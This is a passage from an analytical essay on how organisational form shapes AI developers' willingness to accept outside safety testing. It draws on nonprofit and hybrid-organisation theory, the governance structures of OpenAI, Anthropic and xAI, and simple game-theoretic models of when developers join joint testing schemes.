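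| Legitimacy and support | Paying customers and investors, plus public acceptance if the business is politically exposed | Donors, volunteers, government funders, accreditors, rating agencies and the media | Legislators, ministers and the people who influence them |
| Operational capacity | Efficiency and innovation that keep it ahead of competitors | Output, cost, losses to fraud, staff morale and the strength of its partners | Output and cost, including work done with other organisations |

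An outside safety test could help a nonprofit in every row of the table. It would provide evidence about results that sales figures cannot. Moore also lists accreditors and rating agencies among a nonprofit's "legitimating accounts". These are relationships that bring in goodwill rather than money, and a safety evaluator could serve the same role.

The scorecard even supports joint testing with competitors. Moore thinks nonprofits should see others in their field as partners, because the problems they tackle are usually too big for any one of them to solve, and should give away methods that work. A nonprofit that followed this advice would share its safety failures so that others could avoid them. But Moore acknowledges that nonprofits compete hard for donations and government contracts, which gives them the same reason as a company to hide failures.

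He also gives a reason to be wary of tests. Most organisations have many effects, good and bad, and an organisation that measures only a few of them may improve those at the expense of the rest. For example, a hospital judged on surgical deaths could turn away its sickest patients.

### Objections to public value

Critics often complain that "public value" is so vague that managers can attach it to whatever they already wanted to do. Moore responds that managers should spell out the links between a broad mission and specific goals. "Improve children's health" might lead to "immunise infants", which assumes that immunisation improves children's health, a claim that evidence could refute. He recommends measuring costs, activities and immediate outputs as well as final results, because final results arrive too late to guide daily decisions. According to ANZSOG, a school for public servants in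 Australia and New Zealand, his later book *Recognizing Public Value* (2013) explored how managers could record value "in an accounting sense".

In 2007, the political scientists R. A. W. Rhodes and John Wanna raised the more serious objection that public value would encourage unelected officials to decide what the public needs, which is the job of elected politicians. Moore's framework guards against this by requiring managers to win support from an "authorizing environment" of legislators and others who can withdraw funding and permission. But this requirement makes the framework less reassuring about safety, because managers who need politicians' support have a reason not to look for faults that those politicians would rather not hear about.

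Moore counts donors' satisfaction as part of the value a nonprofit creates, which further blurs the line between support and results. He argues that if the pleasure of buying scented soap counts towards social welfare, so should the pleasure of giving to a good cause. But he says the nonprofit still owes its donors an effective use of their money, and he measures support separately from results. Without that separation, a charity with a harmful programme and excellent publicity could look successful.

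The triangle is also advice to managers, which Moore and his colleagues developed with experienced public executives. It describes what a good manager should consider, with little evidence that typical managers do so. Using it to predict that nonprofits will welcome tests therefore means assuming that they behave as Moore recommends.

### Hansmann's contract failure

Hansmann's article *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) considers nonprofits from the buyer's point of view. Parents who pay a nursery in advance cannot easily tell whether its staff are competent. If the nursery is a company, its owner can hire cheaper staff and keep the savings. A nonprofit's managers cannot keep such savings for themselves, so they have less to gain by cheating. Hansmann called the problem *contract failure*, because ordinary contracts do not protect buyers who cannot judge what they are getting. The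 ban on distributing profit gives these buyers some protection, so a nonprofit's legal form signals that it can be trusted.

The contract failure argument is strongest for donors. Someone who pays to send food to a distant famine may never learn whether it arrived. In a reply to a critic, Hansmann (1981) stressed that contract failure is "much weaker" for services typically sold by commercial nonprofits, which get their income from sales rather than gifts. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* goes further, calling the model "seriously flawed" because it treats donors and customers alike.

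This limits how far the theory applies to testing. Nonprofit hospitals and health insurers mostly sell services, and their patients and members can judge at least some of what they buy. Their nonprofit status may therefore reassure people less than a famine charity's does, so an outside test could add more reassurance.

### A selfish founder's reasons to start a nonprofit

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned Hansmann's argument into a mathematical model that does not depend on anyone being kind. Suppose a founder decides whether to set up a nursery as a company or a nonprofit. Parents pay in advance, and she then chooses how good the care will be. The parents may notice poor care, but they cannot prove it in court, so no contract can rule it out.

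The price that parents will pay depends on the quality they expect:

P = z − m(Q − e)

Here Q is ideal quality and e is expected quality. Parents would pay z for ideal care, and m less for each unit by which they expect the care to fall short.

Once the founder has been paid, better care only adds to her costs. But she loses an amount b, through a damaged reputation or a bad conscience, for each unit that quality falls below the ideal. If she owns a company, she keeps every dollar she saves on care. If she runs a nonprofit, she can spend the surplus only on perquisites, such as a nicer office or longer holidays. A dollar of perquisites is worth d to her, which is less than a dollar in cash.

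She keeps improving the care until the next unit of quality would cost her more than the harm it prevents to her reputation and conscience. If c′(q) is the cost of that unit and b is the value to her of preventing that harm, she stops where c′(q) = b in a company. In a nonprofit, she stops where d × c′(q) = b, or c′(q) = b/d. Since d is less than 1, b/d is larger than b, and since each extra unit of quality costs more than the one before, she reaches a higher quality in the nonprofit. She does so because she gains less by cutting corners, not because running a nonprofit has made her kinder.

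Parents foresee this and pay a nonprofit more. The founder has to decide whether the higher price makes up for taking her surplus in perquisites. As an invented example of this trade-off, let the total cost of care be q²/2, so that c′(q) = q, and let b = 4, d = 0.8, Q = 6, z = 40 and m = 10.

| Nursery | Quality | Price | Cost of care | Surplus | Worth of surplus to founder | Loss of reputation or conscience | Net benefit to founder |
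|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Nonprofit | 5 | 30 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| Company that a test holds to quality 5 | 5 | 30 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 4 | 13.5 |

Without a test, the selfish founder prefers a nonprofit, because parents care a lot about quality. If they cared less (m = 2), she would prefer a company, which would give her 20 rather than 16.4. She would also be more inclined to choose a company if the business were very profitable, because in a nonprofit she would have to take the large surplus in perquisites.

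The last row extends the model to testing. Glaeser and Shleifer mention certification, reputation and competition as other ways to solve the founder's problem. In the example, a test that reliably held the company to quality 5 would be worth 9.5 to the founder. She would choose a tested company over an untested nonprofit if the test cost her less than 3.5. The same test would be worth nothing to the nonprofit, because parents already expect quality 5 from it. A nonprofit would gain only from a test that proved its care was better than people assumed.

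Diamond sellers do not need to be nonprofits because the Gemological Institute of America can certify their stones. The institute is a nonprofit, and Glaeser and Shleifer presume that this helps convince buyers that sellers cannot easily corrupt it. A tester's legal form may therefore matter as much as that of the organisation it tests.

### How much trust does the nonprofit form deserve?

Glaeser and Shleifer cite evidence that for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives, a cheap way to keep patients calm, than nonprofit ones did. But the theory implies that such differences are hard to find, because researchers will struggle to measure quality of care that a court cannot verify. Safety testers will face the same problem. A test that covered only the measurable part could give a company and a nonprofit the same mark even if the nonprofit did better on the rest.

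The model also assumes that parents buy only once. Vlassopoulos (2009), in *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form*, extended it to repeated dealings and found that the founder prefers a company when reputations can last. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Relational Sanctions against Non-Profit Organizations* (2014), a strong enough threat of losing business should, in theory, protect quality under any legal form. Published tests would strengthen that threat by giving buyers information to act on.

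Other critics doubt that nonprofits do what they promise. Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, points out that nonprofit managers are not disciplined by shareholders or takeover bids, and that their boards rarely answer to anyone outside. He expects many nonprofits to drift towards serving their own staff, with competition in outside markets as the main check. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) directly challenges Hansmann, finding that nonprofits are "not generally more trustworthy". It argues that comparing what nonprofit and company managers would personally gain from cheating is the wrong method.

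If these critics are right, nonprofits need safety testing more than their reputation suggests, even though their managers have less reason to want it.

### Conflicting predictions about testing

On Moore's account, a nonprofit should welcome a test because it has no profit figure to show whether it is achieving its mission. Hansmann's account suggests the opposite, because people already trust the nonprofit and the test uses money that could go to the mission. A shared test might even harm the nonprofit by giving a careful company the same seal of approval. Much probably depends on whether funders can choose between nonprofits. *Agents Without Principals* observes that the ban on distributing profit cannot help people choose between two nonprofits, since it applies to both. A nonprofit hospital therefore has a use for a test if it has a nonprofit rival, but may not if it has none.

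On its own, Moore's account gives conflicting predictions for public bodies. They lack sales figures, so they need other evidence that their work is worth its cost, and a good safety record might persuade a legislature to keep funding them. But legislators have different aims, and opponents of a programme can quote a bad result for years. A public body is likely to accept tests when its political supporters are secure and to fear them when its budget is in dispute. A government can also order it to accept inspectors, in which case its participation in joint testing shows compliance rather than willingness.

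A company has the clearest reason to buy a test because its legal form does not give people a reason to trust it. The incentive is strongest where buyers care about quality they cannot see. It is weaker if the company already has a good reputation, or if a failure would mainly hurt people other than its customers. A politically exposed company may want a test even without a commercial reason. Moore and Khagram argue that such companies depend on public legitimacy much as government agencies do. The AI developers that signed the White House Accord fit this description.

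The theories therefore do not rank companies, nonprofits and public bodies by their willingness to test. They suggest that a nonprofit with loyal donors may refuse a test that an unknown company pays for, and that an organisation with both a mission and investors will have several of these motives at once.

### One bad result at three hospitals

Suppose three hospitals share an inspector. One is run by a company, one by a nonprofit and one by a public body. The inspector finds that each gives patients the wrong dose of a drug twice as often as similar hospitals do. Fixing the problem would cost each hospital $2 million a year. The inspector reports to the managers first, and no one has yet decided whether to publish the findings.

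The company could lose patients and contracts with insurers, and its share price could fall. If its managers expect publication to reduce profit by $5 million, they will spend the $2 million to correct the fault. If the report stays confidential and nobody sues, correcting the fault could lower profit. Shareholders would then be better off if the hospital did nothing, and only their consciences and the risk of a leak would give the managers a reason to act. The company's promise to be tested is worth much more to patients if the company has no right to block publication.

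At the nonprofit, the finding is also evidence that the hospital is failing at its mission. Donors may leave, and staff who accept lower pay for the mission may become discouraged. But no owner would have kept the $2 million, so the managers personally give up less by spending it. If a dollar of perquisites is worth 80 cents to them, as in the Glaeser and Shleifer example, the repair costs them the equivalent of $1.6 million rather than $2 million. The bigger danger is that managers will ignore the finding to avoid an embarrassing year, which they can do if the report is confidential and the board answers to nobody outside the hospital.

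The public hospital may lose few patients, because many have nowhere else to go. Its managers are more likely to lose their jobs, and the minister responsible could face hostile questions in parliament. The hospital cannot raise prices or draw on investors to pay for the $2 million repair, so it must find the money in its budget or ask legislators for more, which means telling them about the dosing errors. Its managers would be readier to accept the next inspection if the legislature gave extra money to hospitals that report faults, but dismissing managers for such reports would lead other public hospitals to keep inspectors out.

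## What happens when one organisation has both a mission and investors?

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a public purpose written into their legal form, and investors who expect a return. Researchers have studied this combination in much smaller organisations, such as microfinance lenders, which make small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away, and firms that hire the long-term unemployed. Their main worry is *mission drift*, in which an organisation gradually neglects its social goals in favour of financial ones. Some microfinance lenders charged such high interest that critics doubted they still existed to help the poor.

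Conflict between social and financial goals is normal. In *Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals*, Battilana (2018) draws on her interviews with founders and employees at hundreds of organisations, most of whom said that these goals did not always align. If an evaluator's safety test finds a dangerous fault in a model a week before its release, the organisation may need to delay the release to keep to its mission, which would cost investors a great deal of money.

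### How much do the aims conflict?

In *Multiple Institutional Logics in Organizations* (2014), Marya Besharov and Wendy Smith sorted hybrids into four types by the centrality and compatibility of their institutional logics. An institutional logic is a shared set of beliefs about what an organisation should pursue and how. As Pinz, Englert and Helmig explain in *Organizing logic multiplicity in hybrid organizations* (2024), *centrality* is high when an organisation treats several logics as equally valid and relevant to its work, and *compatibility* is high when those logics call for consistent actions that reinforce one another.

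| | Several logics are central | One logic is central |
|---|---|---|
| **The logics are compatible** | Aligned: little conflict | Dominant: almost no conflict |
| **The logics are incompatible** | Contested: extensive conflict | Estranged: moderate conflict |

Besharov and Smith's scheme suggests how each type of developer would respond to safety testing, although they did not write about that subject. An aligned developer has customers who demand proof of safety, so a test serves both its mission and its sales. A dominant developer decides according to its main aim, with little internal objection. An estranged developer might have a small safety team that wants outside testers but loses the argument to the sales department. In a contested developer, the mission and commercial sides are both strong enough to fight over who the testers are, what they see and whether a bad result delays the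 release. Its promise to accept tests is fragile because the losing side can reopen the question before every launch.

An organisation can also move from one type to another. Besharov and Smith (2025) note in *Reflections on the 2024 AMR Decade Award* that later research has paid more attention to such change. For example, a developer may be aligned while its tests take a week, but become contested when they would delay a release by six months.

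Power inside an organisation also affects what an outside demand achieves. For *Centrality and compatibility of institutional logics when introducing value-based reimbursement* (2021), Eriksson, Levin and Nedlund interviewed 34 people at four private Swedish clinics after the Stockholm region changed how it paid for spinal surgery. The clinics now received a fixed sum for all care related to an operation over the following year, plus a payment that depended on how much pain patients reported afterwards. Under the contract, staff from several professions were also meant to assess each patient, but the region did not punish clinics that ignored this requirement.

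The scheme was meant to encourage joint care, but it strengthened the surgeons, who were already in charge. They had helped to design it and had a place in the management of every clinic, while physiotherapists had done neither. Physiotherapists got more attention than before, but mostly because their work now cost the clinics money, and some clinics told them not to refer patients to outside colleagues. Managers said the payment for good results was too small to matter.

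A study of four clinics in one specialty is weak evidence about AI developers, but it suggests a danger in letting a company's commercial managers negotiate with its evaluators. The company could accept an outside test without giving its own safety staff any more influence.

### Hybrids that have to prove their good intentions

Pache and Santos (2010), in *Inside the hybrid organization*, found that organisations with commercial roots embraced social obligations rather than resisting them. The study covered four French firms that hired long-term unemployed people for up to two years, trained them and sold what they produced. Such firms earn about 80% of their revenue from sales, but they also depend on public subsidies and on help from social agencies.

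Pache and Santos studied two recycling firms and two agencies for temporary workers. In each pair, a social organisation had founded one firm and people from a multinational company had founded the other. The researchers conducted 62 interviews totalling 91 hours and compared the firms on ten practices, including how they distributed profits, whether local people helped to govern each site and whether all sites shared a brand.

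The firms with commercial founders adopted more social practices. Two managers at a large temporary-work company started Work&Co, which followed the social model on six of ten practices. Retired staff of a computer company founded Busitech, which adopted only one commercial practice. Temporg, by contrast, belonged to France's most prominent group in the field and adopted six commercial practices.

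Suspicion explains much of this difference. Officials told Work&Co not to bother applying for the accreditation it needed, because they would never grant it. Its leaders then adopted what one called a "chameleon tactic", forming partnerships with respected local organisations and taking only minority stakes in the new firms. Temporg's founders had worked in the social sector for years, so nobody expected them to exploit the unemployed, and they could borrow commercial methods without losing support. The published version of the study, *Inside the hybrid organization* (2013), concludes that hybrids without legitimacy may "manipulate the templates" available to them to gain acceptance.

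If AI developers behave the same way, the most distrusted ones have the most to gain from visible testing, and a developer with a reputation for caution might skip it. Agreeing to be tested would then be poor evidence of good intentions. Anthropic does not fit this pattern because it has cultivated a reputation for safety yet has one of the longest lists of commitments. The French firms, however, could not operate without accreditation. No American AI developer has needed anything similar, so a distrusted one can carry on without approval.

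### When does a hybrid only pretend?

Pache and Santos found that the four hybrid firms mostly took whole practices from one side or the other. Only 10 of the 40 practices involved decoupling, where a firm follows one side's policy only on paper, or some compromise between the two models. Earlier research had led them to expect a lot of decoupling in hybrids under pressure from two sides.

The researchers suggest that faking a practice is hard to keep up among people who meet regularly, because funders, clients and local partners would eventually notice. Faking also takes effort, and a half-hearted compromise may annoy everyone. ESSEC Knowledge's *Multiple Logics, One Goal?* adds that lip service can work "if stakeholders don't look too closely".

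One of the exceptions, a recycling firm called Socycle, officially adopted strict standard procedures for all its sites, but the sites did not follow them. An inspector reading the manual at head office would have approved of it, but could have seen the problem by spending a day at a site. An audit at the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' levels could miss the same gap between official procedures and actual practice at an AI developer. Embedded evaluators are better placed to find it, as long as they can talk to ordinary staff and see routine work.

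However, taking whole practices from each side creates a subtler risk. A developer might sincerely give outside evaluators excellent access while its commercial managers set release dates exactly as before, so the tests would have no effect on the decision to release.

The French state kept the firms from drifting away from their social purpose. Everyone Pache and Santos interviewed agreed that the firms existed to get people back into work. A public commission decided which firms could operate, and the national employment agency controlled whom they could hire under the scheme, so a firm that dropped its social purpose could lose its place in the field. This suggests that outside control can settle a hybrid's priorities more firmly than its own good intentions can. But all four firms in the study had survived for at least 11 years and grown faster than average, so the study doesn't show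 how often less successful firms only pretended to comply.

### Staff with different loyalties

Julie Battilana and Silvia Dorado compared two Bolivian microfinance lenders, BancoSol and Los Andes, in *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (2010). BancoSol began as a nonprofit that could not meet demand for its loans, and in 1992 it moved its lending into a regulated commercial company. It needed to understand both poor borrowers and banking, so it hired people with experience of one or the other. Its first chief executive spoke of "converting social workers into bankers and bankers into social workers".

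The training failed, and Battilana and three co-authors write in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the two groups resented each other and fought so much that BancoSol could hardly function. Los Andes opened three years later and avoided the problem by hiring graduates with almost no work experience and training them as microfinance loan officers. It also tied their pay to the number and quality of their loans. Los Andes grew more slowly at first, but its approach held up better over time, and BancoSol later adopted a similar one.

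A frontier AI developer employs some people who joined to prevent a catastrophe and others who joined to build and sell a product. If the two groups already distrust each other, one can use an unfavourable test result against the other. Managers who want to avoid this conflict may then prefer an evaluator with a narrow remit, or none at all. Training and pay that reward everyone for finding faults should make outside tests easier to accept.

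Battilana and her co-authors warn, however, that hiring everyone from one sector reduces conflict but makes mission drift more likely, because people fall back on old habits. Los Andes avoided this by hiring beginners, who learn what their employer teaches them. But a developer that trains its staff to share one view of risk may have few people left who would notice if that view were wrong. Such a company might need an outside tester more than BancoSol would have, and would find one less disruptive. *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* also finds that hiring and training can reduce tension only up to a point.

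### Whom does the board answer to?

If staff cannot settle a conflict between mission and money, the board has to. In *The governance of social enterprises*, Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014) identify two difficulties for a hybrid's board. It must account for both social and financial performance, and it must answer to several groups that can each claim to be the group it serves. They expect the board to guard against mission drift by deciding which objectives come first.

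The problem varies with how the hybrid makes its money. Ebrahim and colleagues, as described by TriplePundit, distinguish *differentiated* hybrids, which earn money from one activity and spend it on another, from *integrated* ones, whose customers are also the people they aim to help. Streetwize, a Belgian consultancy that funds a charity taking lessons to street children, is differentiated. Its board has to make sure that the consultancy does not become an end in itself. A microfinance lender is integrated, because it helps borrowers by lending to them. It drifts from its mission when it raises its prices or starts seeking richer customers.

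AI developers are less integrated than they look. They sell the models that they say will benefit humanity, but most of humanity does not buy them, and sales figures leave out any harm to people who are not customers. The board can learn something about that harm from an outside test, but the test helps only if somebody with power over the board cares about the result. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given that power to very different people.

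### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a subsidiary that could take investors' money, with a cap on their returns. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, with ordinary shares and no cap. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Built to Benefit Everyone* (2025), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

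The foundation owns only a quarter of the shares in OpenAI Group, but it appoints all the directors and can remove them. Smaller hybrids have used the same design. Embrace, a nonprofit that developed a cheap incubator for premature babies, set up a company to attract capital and kept a stake that let the nonprofit protect the mission.

OpenAI did not have full control over the change, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charitable assets. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection, and California's signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Both set conditions. On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety and security committee can require safeguards and halt the release of a model. The committee's chair sits on the foundation's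 board but cannot be a director of the company.

These terms rank the two aims in advance. Pinz and colleagues studied 14 nonprofit microfinance organisations in Peru and Bolivia and found that the successful ones also ranked their goals and built their culture around that ranking. Pinz and colleagues had little data on failed lenders, so they could not show that ranking goals prevents failure. But it should at least make a bad test result easier to handle, since managers know which goal takes priority.

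The weakness is in who enforces the ranking. When OpenAI completed the change, almost all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so most of them would have to overrule themselves to overrule the company. The committee also depends on what OpenAI's staff choose to tell it unless outside evaluators can report to it directly, and its power to stop a release does not oblige OpenAI to give evaluators access. OpenAI cancelled a release over safety concerns in September 2026, but it did so voluntarily, which does not show whether the committee could force it to.

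### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware law does not rank these. A company can bind itself in its charter or bylaws to seek third-party certification, but the law does not require this. A developer can therefore be a public benefit corporation without ever letting outsiders test its models.

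Anthropic added a second safeguard, which it described in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of the company's directors, eventually a majority. The trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, cannot order a particular test, but they can choose directors who would and replace directors who refuse.

A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust arrangement without the trust's consent. Anthropic justified this by calling the trust an experiment that might go wrong. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), objected that Anthropic had not published how large that majority must be. If a few big investors could reach it together, the trustees might hesitate to insist on something those investors strongly opposed.

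The two structures differ most in speed. OpenAI's committee can stop a single release. Anthropic's trust works through board elections, which are better suited to changing a company's general direction than to quickly settling a dispute over one model.

### xAI gives up its public purpose

Elon Musk registered xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the same legal form. By May 2024 xAI had dropped the status, while Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its mission. CNBC reported the change only in August 2025. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026.

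If a company can drop its public purpose without anyone noticing, that purpose did not commit it to much. Mair, Mayer and Lutz's *Navigating Institutional Plurality* (2015) gives some reason to think such weak commitments are not unusual. They surveyed 70 social enterprises and found that one type relied on a single logic when setting up its governance. Organisations of this type may be hybrid mainly for symbolic reasons.

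Despite the loss of the status, xAI agreed to government tests in 2026 and SpaceX signed the White House Accord. Musk has also called for rivals to test one another's models. Because he controls SpaceX, he could probably arrange xAI's part of such an exchange faster than OpenAI or Anthropic could arrange theirs, but he could cancel it just as quickly.

### Who can order or end a test?

In all three companies, managers make and end agreements with evaluators under the authority of a board. The companies differ in who can overrule the managers.

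| Developer | Who can order, refuse or end voluntary testing | Who can replace those people | Who else can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Managers and the board of OpenAI Group | The OpenAI Foundation | The foundation's safety committee, by requiring safeguards or halting a release; the two attorneys general, by enforcing their conditions |
| Anthropic | Managers and the board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for its part of the board, other shareholders for the rest | Shareholders, by suing directors who fail to balance the company's interests |
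| xAI | Musk and the managers of SpaceX | Musk, through his votes in SpaceX | Nobody with a special duty to a public purpose |

None of these structures gives an evaluator a right to continue testing. The foundation and the trust can protect outside testing only if their own members want it. Contracts with evaluators may limit how suddenly a company can end a test, though, and a government could make testing compulsory, as Australia plans to.

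If OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares as planned, they would have to tell investors about serious risks, and investors could sue if misled. A listed developer that advertised independent tests and then quietly ended them would be taking a legal risk, so listing could make a casual promise more binding. However, its lawyers might respond to that risk by describing the tests as vaguely as possible.

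Listing would also make it much easier to sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose. In Delaware, shareholders normally need to hold at least 2% of the company together to sue. For a listed company, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. If a developer were worth $500 billion, the requirement would fall from $10 billion of shares to $2 million. A small charity's endowment could then hold enough shares to sue, which previously only a very large investor could do. But only shareholders have this right, so it does not help members of the public harmed by an unsafe model.

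The foundation and the trust keep their special powers when a company lists on a stock exchange, unless the company changes those powers. The people who use them would probably face more pressure, because a delay after a bad test result would visibly lower the share price and reduce the savings of employees who hold shares.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

An organisation can also use its mission to argue for keeping up with competitors. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic linked more capable models to stronger safeguards and promised to pause development if it could not put them in place. It removed that promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

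Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others carried on, because those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead" (*Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026).

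This reasoning assumes that Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, that the benefits of its research outweigh the risk its own models add, and that a pause would not persuade anyone else to slow down. These assumptions could all be true, but they are also convenient for Anthropic's investors, because they imply that the same decision serves both the mission and the investors' financial interests. A company that was drifting from its mission would therefore also have strong reason to believe them.

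Chris Painter of METR, which had reviewed a draft of the new policy, told TIME that the change was understandable but worrying. He welcomed its emphasis on published risk reports but was concerned that, without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Another objection is that the new policy keeps the possibility of a pause mainly for times when pausing would set Anthropic back least. The old promise was valuable because it applied even when a pause would be a serious setback, as it would be in a close race.

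Later events partly fit Anthropic's explanation. If it objected only to pausing alone, it should have favoured a joint slowdown, and Amodei called for one in September. But calling for one is much easier than carrying it out. His decision to admit METR's staff is better evidence, because they can see things that would embarrass the company.

The February policy also provided for outside experts to review some of Anthropic's risk reports, so Anthropic accepted more scrutiny even as it committed to less in response. Suppose METR concludes in 2027 that the safeguards on a new model are inadequate. Anthropic would have had to pause under the original policy if it could not fix them, but under the new one it could agree with METR and still continue because a rival was close behind.

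No outsider had to approve the change. Earlier versions of the policy let the board amend it after consulting the trust, so the trustees could object to an amendment but not veto it. OpenAI made a similar allowance in April 2025, when its Preparedness Framework said the company might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies' commitments now depend partly on how their competitors behave.

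## When does it pay to join if rivals may stay out?

If a developer accepts demanding safety tests and its rivals refuse, it may release its products later than they do and lose customers. If the rivals accept the same tests, the tests delay all of them and put none at a disadvantage. An organisation's decision to join therefore depends on both what it values and what it expects its rivals to do. A small model shows how these two factors interact.

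### A threshold for joining

An organisation that joins a testing scheme makes its product safer by an amount s. It gives that safety a weight w, which is higher if it cares more about its mission. It also gets private benefits b, such as customers' trust, lower liability or lighter regulation, and pays a direct cost c for the tests and its staff's time. If its rivals stay out, it suffers a competitive loss d. Staying out is worth zero. (The letters have different meanings here from those in the nursery example.)

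If q is the chance that the rivals join, the expected value of joining is

ws + b − c − (1 − q)d

This is above zero when

q > 1 − (ws + b − c)/d

The right-hand side is a threshold. It shows how confident an organisation must be that its rivals will join before it should join too.

Cedar and Maple are two invented developers. Cedar cares mostly about profit (w = 0.1), while Maple puts much more weight on its mission (w = 0.5). Let s = 10, b = 2, c = 3 and d = 8. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real AI developers.

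Cedar values the safety gain at 1, which together with the private benefits of 2 just equals the cost of 3. Its threshold is therefore 1, and it gains nothing by joining even if it is certain that its rivals will join. Maple values the same safety gain at 5, so joining is worth 4 if its rivals join and −4 if they don't, which gives it a threshold of 0.5.

Suppose insurers offer cheaper cover to developers that accept the tests, which raises b to 5. Cedar's threshold falls to 0.625 and Maple's to 0.125. If the two are each other's only rivals, the cheaper cover also changes what Maple can expect of Cedar. Without it, Maple could work out that Cedar had no reason to join, and would have stayed out despite its mission. With it, Maple needs only a small chance that Cedar will join, and Cedar can safely follow once Maple has publicly joined. An incentive that wins over the more commercial developer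 may therefore bring in the mission-driven one too.

More rivals make joining riskier. Suppose Maple avoids the competitive loss only if every rival joins, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so. With three rivals, the chance that all of them join is 51%, just above Maple's threshold. With four, it falls to 41%, so Maple should stay out.

In practice, however, developers' decisions depend on one another. Altman, for instance, made his pledge on evaluators only after Amodei had made one. Rivals may be much more likely to join if a developer moves first than if it waits, so a developer considering moving first should ask how likely they are to join once it has.

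### When a mission makes joining harder

Maple may also fear that if tests slow it down, a less careful rival will win the market and do serious damage. Suppose it puts that harm at h = 8 and gives it the same weight as safety, 0.5. This makes losing to the rival worse for Maple by 0.5 × 8 = 4, so d rises from 8 to 12 and its threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it withdrew its promise to pause.

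| | Cedar's threshold | Maple's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Private benefits of 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Private benefits of 5 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Private benefits of 2, counting harm by a careless rival | 1 | 0.67 |
| Private benefits of 5, counting harm by a careless rival | 0.66 | 0.42 |

Maple is still more willing to join than Cedar in every row. With the harm included, the threshold becomes 1 − (ws + b − c)/(d + wh), and a stronger mission lowers it as long as s × d is greater than (b − c) × h. When b is 5, this is true until h reaches 40, which is four times the safety gain. A developer that expected a rival to cause a catastrophe could easily put the harm above 40, and a stronger mission would then make it less willing to join.

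This fear depends on Maple's belief that it is more careful than Cedar, whose engineers may believe the opposite. A joint test could show who is right. If Cedar's safeguards proved as good as Maple's, Maple would have no reason to count the extra harm, and its threshold would return to 0.5. Anthropic got some evidence of this kind from its 2025 exchange with OpenAI, whose reasoning models compared well with Anthropic's. A first round of tests may therefore make the next round easier to agree on, unless the results confirm the fear.

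### Assurance game or prisoner's dilemma?

If two developers like Maple face each other, and neither counts the extra harm, each gets the following payoffs.

| | The other joins | The other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **It joins** | 4 | −4 |
| **It stays out** | 0 | 0 |

Two developers each do best if both join. But a developer that expects the other to stay out should stay out too, so they can both stay out even when each would join if the other did. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, or stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each developer will join if it is confident enough that the other will, so no threat of punishment is needed.

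In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a developer that stays out can gain more than 4 by exploiting its rival's delay. Each developer would then stay out even if it were certain the other would join.

The difference matters because an assurance game, or stag hunt, is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that any change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. Repeated dealings can also make a prisoner's dilemma more like an assurance game, because if a company refuses to cooperate this year, its rivals may refuse next year. Repetition helps less if AI advances so fast that a single round decides who leads.

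Maple could avoid facing the tests alone by signing an agreement that takes effect only when its main rivals have signed. Signing would then be worth 4 if they signed and 0 if they didn't, so Maple could sign however much it doubted them. Such a conditional promise helps organisations that want joint testing but are afraid to go first. It would not help those that don't want it, such as Cedar if its private benefits were only 2.

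Developers would also have to agree on what happens when a model fails. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer should pause its work if its model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and other developers should then pause work on similar models. In one version, a single auditor tests several developers' models and tells all of them about a failure. The developer whose model failed would lose less ground to its rivals, which reduces d.

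The proposal has a lot of support in principle. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect such capabilities. But by default, nobody would monitor or enforce a coordinated pause. A developer that paused could not be sure that the others had too, so it would face the assurance problem again when it had most to lose. Binding contracts, or an auditor with the power to inspect documents and interview staff, would reduce that uncertainty.

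### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, identify five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on responsible development. Joining a testing scheme is a form of cooperation in their sense, though they were not writing specifically about outside tests. The table applies each factor to the two Maples. Each row except the one for trust changes one payoff by 2 points.

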